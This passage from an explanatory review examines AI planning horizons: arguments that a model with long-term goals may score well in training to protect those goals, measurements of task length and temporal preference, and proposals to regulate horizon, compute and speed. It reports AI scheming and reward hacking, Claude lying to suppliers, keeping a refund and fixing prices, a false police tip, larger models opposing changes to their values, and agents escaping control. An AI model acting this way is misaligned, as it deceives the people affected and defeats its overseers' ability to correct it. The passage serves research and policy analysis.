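Lindner agreed that such a strategy could earn the most approval but doubted that training would find it, since the early steps would have to win approval for leading to that strategy. Filan replied with a story about an AI that makes chemicals and accidentally produces one that slightly intoxicates its overseer. The overseer foresees feeling good about the result and approves, which rewards the AI for making stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the logic but thought such cases would be rare. The story works only if the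 overseer can foresee their own approval but not what is wrong with it.

#### Scoring well to protect a goal

Paul Christiano's 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman described a second mechanism. If a model happens to acquire a long-term goal during training, it has a reason to score well, because training might otherwise change that goal and make the model less likely to achieve it. Almost any long-term goal gives a model this reason, but very few short-term goals lead to equally good scores. Good scores therefore don't show which kind of goal a model has. Christiano roughly estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

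Ben Edelman expected models with suitable short-term goals to score better. Training can teach such a model, over many episodes, what works, while a model with an unrelated goal has to work out in each episode that it should try to score well. Carlsmith similarly notes that models that scheme need extra reasoning that other models don't. Edelman added that this kind of deception would have to happen extremely consistently to defeat his and Barak's argument.

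Christiano agreed that it would probably be inconsistent, especially if developers tried to prevent it, and that this would make the situation much better. But developers might not be able to tell the two kinds of model apart. Removing the models that tamper with their evaluations could then favour the deceptive ones, as in Christiano's first mechanism.

Training might even lengthen a model's horizon. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, while its developers want it to do honest and harmless science. Training could correct the model's goal, or it could extend that goal into the indefinite future. The model would then do good science for now to protect its chance of pursuing its curiosity later.

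But training proceeds by tiny adjustments, each of which has to improve the score. Making the curiosity last slightly longer probably wouldn't produce a schemer, so the score may not improve until the change is large. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the synapses of a man who wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him devote himself to the distant future. The obstacle resembles a fitness valley in evolution. Carlsmith doesn't rule the story out, because people have underestimated before what small improvements can achieve, as when they thought eyes couldn't evolve.

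### Long episodes compared with long-range judgements

Developers who want a model to do long-range work could train it on long episodes. In Carlsmith's example, an episode lasts a month, and training penalizes the model for ignoring consequences within that month. Training still puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything later, but Carlsmith suspects that practice at thinking about the future makes goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely. He also has a "very hazy" intuition, which he can't justify, that a model used to caring about the next month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one used to caring about the next five minutes.

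This method becomes too slow for longer tasks. If a company wants a model to maximize profit over the next year, it has to wait a year to score each attempt. The company could instead use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to raise profit over the year. If that worked, it would have deliberately given the model a goal that extends beyond the episode.

Carlsmith sees two problems with training on forecasts. First, it can encourage the model to look as far ahead as the people scoring it do, even if the episode is short. Second, forecasts are less informative than real outcomes. The scorers might correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others, which a reward based on actual outcomes could take into account. Training on forecasts therefore makes it harder to tell a goal the company wants from a similar but dangerous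 one.

But if the people scoring the model judge well and are hard to manipulate, a model may score no higher in training by scheming than by simply pursuing long-term profit.

MONA has some of the same weaknesses, since its overseer also rewards expected future usefulness and may consider results well after the episode ends. Developers could tell the overseer to consider only the assigned task and only results before a certain date. The model might still learn to value those results without learning the date limit.

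## What tests show about how far ahead current AI systems reach

If a long horizon makes AI systems dangerous, it matters how far ahead today's systems reach. Researchers have measured how long a task a system can finish, how it chooses between money now and money later, how long it can run before it loses track of what it is doing, and how many steps ahead its network computes before it acts. All four measures go by names like "horizon" or "planning", but a system can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a chess network may compute several moves ahead but be unable to run a shop for a day.

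### The length of task a system can finish

The best-known figure is METR's task-length time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. The AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

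chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 0.8, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 8 minutes.

A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

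Time horizons have grown quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The second estimate had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test such a model properly.

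In November METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). At that rate, it grows tenfold each year. In January Cotra had expected models to reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours.

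The doubling time depends on the starting year. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024.

#### How solid the numbers are

The trend is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Including those attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.

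Other corrections shorten the estimated horizons. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate because the models had achieved them by reward hacking.

Multiplying task length by the same factor can also raise difficulty by very different amounts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

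#### Why a long task may need little lookahead

The task-length horizon measures how much work a system can complete, not how far ahead it plans. It also differs from the time the system spends working, because AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR does not count a set of independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. This takes a good memory, but the programmer does not need to foresee the tenth problem while fixing the first. The lock with clicking switches has the same structure.

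The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7% per hour. Halving that rate doubles the horizon to 80 hours. An agent could therefore double its horizon by making fewer mistakes, or by noticing more of them, without looking further ahead.

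Some long tasks do require foresight, and models seem weaker on these. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, whose value depends on what researchers would later learn from them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below it. There are too few of these judgement tasks to support a trend yet.

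Results on everyday work are lower too. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and from Google to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes on the companies' own work. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer.

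The OpenAI figures are less contradictory than they look, because success rates of 46% at about three hours and 80% at 16 minutes would both fit a single curve with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is still far short of a working week. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could have done, an objection Naam discusses, and part from the extrapolation, which starts from a general capability index instead of METR's own tests of those models. The rest is probably because real work is much messier than tasks that can be checked automatically.

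### What models choose between now and later

Questions about money come closer to measuring how much weight a system gives to the future. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered language models $1,000 now or a larger sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They varied the later sum to find the amount at which a model was equally likely to pick either option. If that amount is $2,000 for a delay of 20 months, for example, the model gives money 20 months away half the weight of money now.

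Hyperbolic discounting fitted the larger models better than geometric discounting did. The two curves can differ a lot at long delays. If both give a weight of 50% at 20 months, the geometric curve falls to 12.5% at 60 months, while the hyperbolic one falls only to 25%. People discount roughly hyperbolically, and models learn from human text, so the larger models may simply be better at reproducing human answers.

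*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models tested discount later payments less than people do. The test was a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Human discount rates averaged about 0.013 per day, and the models' rates were three to eight times lower. At the average human rate, a payment loses half its value after about 77 days, compared with roughly 230 to 615 days at the models' rates.

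These results are weak evidence of concern for the distant future. Someone who can save or borrow at 5% a year has good reason to use a discount rate of about 0.00014 per day, far lower than the rates that either the people or the models showed. A model that has learned some finance will therefore tend to recommend waiting, and it never receives the money itself.

The answers also change easily with the prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, measured how much a model's choices shift between prompts that emphasize the future and those that emphasize the present. Two models built for step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt was future-oriented, but adapted only partly to the identity or location of the person they were deciding for. Models that reasoned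 correctly about time also took a future-oriented view when deciding for themselves as AI systems.

Telling a model to reason step by step has no consistent effect on its patience. In tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, it made a model with 4 billion parameters more biased towards the present and one with 8 billion more patient.

#### Choosing something that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models account for a deadline. They offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the prompt required results within one to five years, only the smaller sum met the deadline.

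Qwen3-4B, the small open model studied most closely, picked the impossible option about half the time. The order of the options largely determined its choice, and the size of the later reward made almost no difference. Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a crude two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines.

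Qwen's failure is odd because the network contains the relevant information. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could tell short-term from long-term content with 99.2% accuracy at one layer. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, this ordering disappeared, leaving only a preference for the short or the long option.

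Steering, which adds a fixed pattern of activity to the network, could also shift the model's preference towards either short-term or long-term completions. At the best setting, it raised the odds of a long-term completion relative to a short-term one about 3.4-fold. In open-ended answers, the model moved from dealing with urgent problems to talking about strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse. Steering worked best several layers before the one where the probe detected the concept most clearly, so finding a concept in a network doesn't by itself show where it affects behaviour.

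These experiments measure how much a model cares about later outcomes, or at least how much it talks as if it does, and none of them requires the model to give up anything real.

### Staying on course over long runs

A model whose answers favor a larger sum in ten years might still lose track of its goal within hours. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests for this with a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order stock, set prices and keep the machine full. A full run takes more than 20 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent also has to keep notes.

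The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average net worth of about $2,200 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476, less than it started with. Every model had runs that went wrong after it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant. In one run, Claude decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

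In these failures, the models seem to have had trouble recovering from a false belief. A person who expects a delivery on Tuesday and finds none will usually check the date, but the models often drew further conclusions from the mistake. Running out of memory doesn't explain the failures as well, since they showed no clear tendency to start when the model's window of readable text filled up.

Later models did much better. Andon Labs, which created the test, released a harder version in November 2025 that simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about $5,000 on it and, in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000. Both were far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn.

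These tests measure how long an agent can stay coherent, which doesn't require planning far ahead. A vending machine needs restocking every few days, so an agent that looks only one delivery ahead could run it for years if it never got confused.

#### Whether errors become less systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question about long runs. When a model fails, is it steadily pursuing the wrong thing or just being erratic? They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

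error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent mistakes to 1 for completely erratic ones.

The tests covered science questions, software tasks and questions about safety, with models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain it. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent, or even less so.

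Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal. If so, long planning horizons are somewhat less worrying, because an agent can't carry out a plan that takes months unless it keeps pursuing the same goal.

However, incoherence is measured as variance's share of total error, so it can rise without the danger falling. For example, if an older model has 0.4 of squared bias and 0.1 of variance, and a newer one has 0.05 of each, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% even though the newer model has less of both kinds of error. Incoherence could also rise while a model becomes both more erratic and more consistently wrong.

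Variance is also easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. This doesn't work for an email that an agent has already sent, but it would work for plans that several copies of the agent discuss before anyone acts. A system of many erratic copies could therefore be much steadier than any one of them.

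### Lookahead inside networks

The evidence so far comes from how systems behave. Interpretability researchers have looked for planning depth more directly, by studying the internal workings of neural networks.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search, but the network also plays well without the search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, on puzzles with one clearly best line of play. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Disturbing the network's activity at the square where that later move would land harmed its choice of the current move much more than disturbing most other squares did. The network was evidently using the later move to choose the current one, which the probe alone could not have shown. Cruz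 (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of lookahead up to seven moves in some positions.

Similar planning can appear in a network with no built-in search. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. Its network represented where the agent was going to walk and which way it was going to push each box. These internal plans improved when the agent had more time to compute, and editing them changed what the agent did. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar Sokoban agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, apparently to gain time to compute.

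Language models plan ahead in at least one well-studied case. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated the concept "rabbit" before writing any of the second line, then wrote a line that led up to the word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

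Next-token training partly rewards a model for preparing for later tokens while it predicts the current one. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) tested how much this incentive matters by training models without it. The incentive clearly mattered on an artificial task designed to require preparation. It mattered little on ordinary text, where most of what helped with later tokens was also useful for the current one. Preparation for later tokens increased with model size.

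None of these results sets a limit on how far ahead a language model can plan. A model can write a ten-month plan into its notes and then follow it one step at a time. The findings about models' internals cover only what happens before the model writes its first word. Agents that reason at length probably do most of their planning in the text, where people can read it as long as the text accurately records the reasoning.

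### Whether the measures rise together

The studies mostly used different models, so they allow few direct comparisons. In one of the few, the task-length horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, and earnings in the simulated business rose from about $5,000 to about $8,000. Leading commercial models also do better than small open ones on the deadline test. One would expect these results if general ability improves every kind of competence.

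The measures of preference and consistency don't follow this pattern as neatly. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models can make more erratic errors on hard tasks. Thinking step by step made one model more patient and another less. A network can also look ahead internally without having any of the other traits, as the chess network does. A task horizon of a working week is not evidence that a model plans a week ahead, still less that it cares what happens next week.

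There is less evidence on whether planning further ahead makes AI systems more harmful. When Claude Opus 4.6 set its record in the simulated business, Andon Labs also reported that it had promised a customer a refund and never sent it, lied to suppliers, and arranged prices with competitors. The most successful long-run agent behaved worst, but this is weak evidence that long horizons cause harm. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance after a year, and only the price-fixing needed much patience, since keeping the refund raised its balance at once.

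Longer tasks also give a model more chances to do harm, even if nothing about the model changes. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful action in each hour of work, the chance that it takes at least one is 0.1% in a one-hour task and about 4% in a forty-hour task. A study that found more harm in models with longer task horizons would have to account for this before attributing the extra harm to foresight.

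Anthropic's incidents don't show a simple link either. The false police tip came from a small model on a short task, and in simulation the newer Mythos 5.1 did severe harm less often than Mythos 5.

In tests of stated preferences, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed. Larger models also fit the hyperbolic discounting curve better, but the two trends may be unrelated even though both increase with model size.

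A better test would change one kind of horizon and keep the model the same. Researchers could steer a single model to be more or less inclined towards the long term, then see whether this changes how often it deceives people or resists shutdown, with a second steering direction unrelated to time as a control. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have shown only that such steering changes a small model's choices and the tone of its answers. If steering also changed how often a capable agent misbehaved on tasks of the same length, that would be much stronger evidence about long horizons than another doubling on METR's chart.

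## Limits on horizon, compute and speed in rules and proposals

Each view of the danger implies a different limit. If the danger is a long horizon, the law should limit how far ahead a system plans or cares. METR's time horizons would be a poor basis for that limit, since a system can finish a week-long task without looking a week ahead. If the danger is strength, the closest thing officials can measure is the computing power used in training. If the danger is speed, the law should limit how much a system can do before people respond. If it is a series of short steps, the law should limit how many the system takes in a row. Officials can check some of these quantities before any harm occurs, but not all of them.

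### Banning capable long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues make the strictest proposal. Their 2024 article argued that a capable long-term planner would have a strong incentive to escape human control. They would ban developers from building such agents above a certain level of capability, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. The ban covers building as well as release because Cohen and colleagues don't think anyone can safely test a finished agent.

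A regulator would have to decide whether a planned system is a long-term planning agent and whether it would be capable enough to be dangerous. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen suggested defining these agents in law. To judge capability, he would list the abilities an agent needs to escape control, then estimate what resources and training could produce them. A developer who used that level of resources and training to build such an agent would be breaking the law even if the agent had never done anything dangerous.

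Cohen called training compute a "rough" and "crude" way to draw the line, and didn't know where the line should go. He mentioned figures from 10 to the power of "20 something" up to "30 something" operations. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he doesn't expect them to do anything radically superhuman, however well they imitate.

In practice, this limit on horizon is a limit on compute combined with a description of the training method. An advantage is that developers know the compute and the method before training starts. The rule is easiest to apply to an agent that learns from rewards added up over a year.

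Cohen said in 2024 that "we don't really know" which group language models belong to. They were technically reinforcement learners, but they got most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, so the exemption for imitators would probably cover fewer of the leading models now.

Inspecting a trained model doesn't settle how far ahead it optimizes, because the discount factor is a setting in the training program and no number in the network gives the model's horizon. Testing the model with choices between earlier and later rewards helps only if it doesn't recognize the test. Training records are more reliable, but they show what training rewarded rather than what the model learned.

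Episode length can also be misleading. In Carlsmith's example, a manager scores an AI each day on its likely effect on ten-year profits. The episodes formally last a day, but the company is deliberately training a long-term planner. A law based on episode length would miss this, while one based on the designers' purpose would require officials to prove that purpose.

Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems. Cohen would relax it as researchers learn to tell these systems apart from dangerous ones. Companies would also have a reason to evade the ban. In the abstract of a talk, Cohen says that the known solutions, including myopia, seem to make systems less capable, and concludes that countries will need to coordinate to avoid a race to the bottom.

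### Recording the horizon or measuring persistence

A more modest proposal is to require designers to record the horizon they chose. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that describes what a reinforcement-learning system optimizes, how far ahead it plans, and which alternatives its designers rejected. Designers would file it before the system goes into use and update it as they learn how the system behaves.

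Gilbert and colleagues use a self-driving car to show why the choice of planning horizon matters. With too short a horizon, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. With too long a horizon, it may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for a busy junction miles ahead. They conclude that neither long nor short horizons are inherently good, which is an argument against a single legal maximum for all systems.

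These reports would take little effort to produce, and regulators could read them before anything went wrong. But like other training records, they would cover only what the designers intended, and they wouldn't stop anyone from choosing a dangerous horizon.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes training probes to detect three traits in a model's internal activity: how rigid its preferences are, how independently it works, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. Developers could then adjust each trait with a slider, and the law could set a maximum, with lower limits for sensitive uses.

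A system can be persistent without having a long horizon. It may try a hundred ways around an obstacle to finish a five-minute task, yet give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. Anthropic attributed most of its models' unintended actions on real websites to persistence, so limiting persistence might have helped more in those cases than limiting the horizon.

Boddy and Joseph had not tested their method when they proposed it. In steering experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, the layer where a probe detected a concept best was not the layer where changing that concept had the most effect, which is some reason for caution. A legal maximum would not make sense until someone had shown that a lower reading reliably means less dangerous behaviour.

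### Counting actions between human checks

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would instead limit how many actions an agent takes before a person has to step in, which addresses the worry that short steps add up. Designers can leave obviously dangerous actions, such as launching a weapon, off the list of things an agent may do, but they can't easily rule out a sequence of thousands of harmless-looking actions that ends in disaster.

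In its simplest form, the rule extends the limit one action at a time. Once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence for it. They might count only actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, not the tokens a model writes while thinking. If several agents work together, the limit would cover their combined actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

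Counting an agent's actions is easy, but showing that they rarely lead to disaster is much harder. An agent with ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty actions, too many to test, so testers would have to rely on a sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in a million ends in disaster, they would need about three million runs without a disaster. This also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test.

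Even gradual extensions of the limit can add up to a large increase in risk. Suppose each extra action multiplies the risk by 1.1. No single extension would look alarming, but after 100 of them the risk would be almost 14,000 times as high. A regulator would have to compare each new limit with the original as well as the previous one.

The rule also places no limit on speed. An agent allowed 1,000 actions would use them up in about 17 hours at one per minute, or in ten seconds at 100 per second. If a person approves each batch without much thought, the steps can still add up, so a company could become dependent on its AI without ever breaking the rule.

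### Training compute as a measure of strength

Nobody can directly measure how strong a model will be before it exists, so lawmakers have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its training, as a proxy. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has extra duties, such as providing technical documentation.

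In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, uses the same figure to define the frontier models it covers. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties, while Cohen and colleagues would use one to decide what developers may build.

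Developers can estimate the figure before they start training. A common formula, which Osogami cites, is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That works out to roughly 4 × 10²⁵ training operations, four times the EU threshold but less than half of California's.

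*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that risk is likely to rise with compute, because an agent with more compute is more likely to have the abilities it needs to escape control and could do more damage if it escaped. Osogami agrees that training compute has predicted the abilities of most language models fairly well, because they share a similar design. But the exact thresholds are arbitrary and become outdated as developers find ways to get the same ability from less training.

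The more serious criticism of limits on training compute is that a model can become more capable after training by using more compute when it runs. An optimizer that picks the best of 10,000 sampled answers is far more likely to choose a reward hack than one that picks the best of 10, even though both used the same training compute.

Limiting run-time compute as well would be difficult. It isn't clear where one run ends, because an agent can save its results and another agent can continue from them. Several people can also run copies of the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other. Osogami adds that an agent may search for a good sequence of steps and then train itself to produce that sequence directly. The next run would need very little computing power and still benefit from the earlier search, much as a value function lets an agent act well without searching.

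Training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, but it doesn't show whether a model is careful or reckless, or whether it plans for the long term or imitates text.

### Trading halts

Financial markets already have rules about speed. A five-second trading pause helped stop the Flash Crash, and two years later US regulators approved broader automatic halts. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous close stops trading in US shares for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These market-wide halts were triggered four times in March 2020. Another rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

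An exchange can halt trading based only on the price, which it already tracks, without knowing which program caused a fall or why. Some harm has to happen first, but a halt can prevent much more, and exchanges can sometimes cancel bad trades afterwards.

A similar automatic stop could help with fast AI agents. The error-prone program that took 100 actions per second made about 60 damaging mistakes before its operators could stop it. If an automatic check stopped it within a second, the expected number of damaging mistakes would be 0.1.

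An automatic halt needs something to detect, though. Markets have prices, but no single number shows when an AI agent is doing harm. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unreported for 81 days, and a halt would not have helped unless someone had thought to watch for that kind of action.

### Waiting periods before a model helps build the next one

A waiting period limits speed without anyone having to detect harm first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes one in an outline for US legislation that also includes risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. A company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, according to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). A government agency could lengthen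 the wait.

Anthropic, which Amodei runs, is trying a shorter version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making AI more capable. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

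Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The estimates are medians of wide ranges, and those for waiting periods assume the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
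| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining gains much less time. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research continues during the delay.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the same forecasting model as Lifland, so their results don't independently confirm his. They explain that a waiting period adds so little delay because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

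A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose each new model makes research r times as fast as the one before. During the wait, the company works at the old speed instead of the new one, so the next model arrives later by

length of the wait × (1 − 1/r)

If r is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays the next model by about 5 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 20. Over six generations, the delays add up to 28 and 120 days. If the company stopped all its research during each wait, the totals would be 84 and 360 days. The value 1.5 is only an illustration, but the formula shows that waiting matters most when a new model is a big improvement.

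The length of the wait is easy to check, but what the rule covers is less clear. Officials would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimate for 60–90 days generously assumes that the wait applies to each of these improvements. Officials would also have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, although some work, such as finding out why a model makes mistakes, helps with both.

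The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the 14-day wait over time. He says the delay in pretraining let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix over 18,000 security problems, which may be worth more than 2 to 3 days. Häggström thinks the commitment is hopelessly inadequate. Lifland welcomes waiting periods but wants longer ones, and would also cap the computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Amodei, however, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

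The right length for a wait also depends on how long it takes to examine a model. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and two researchers needed nearly a month to check a single attack on a weakened cipher. A 90-day wait would leave enough time for either, but a 14-day wait would not.
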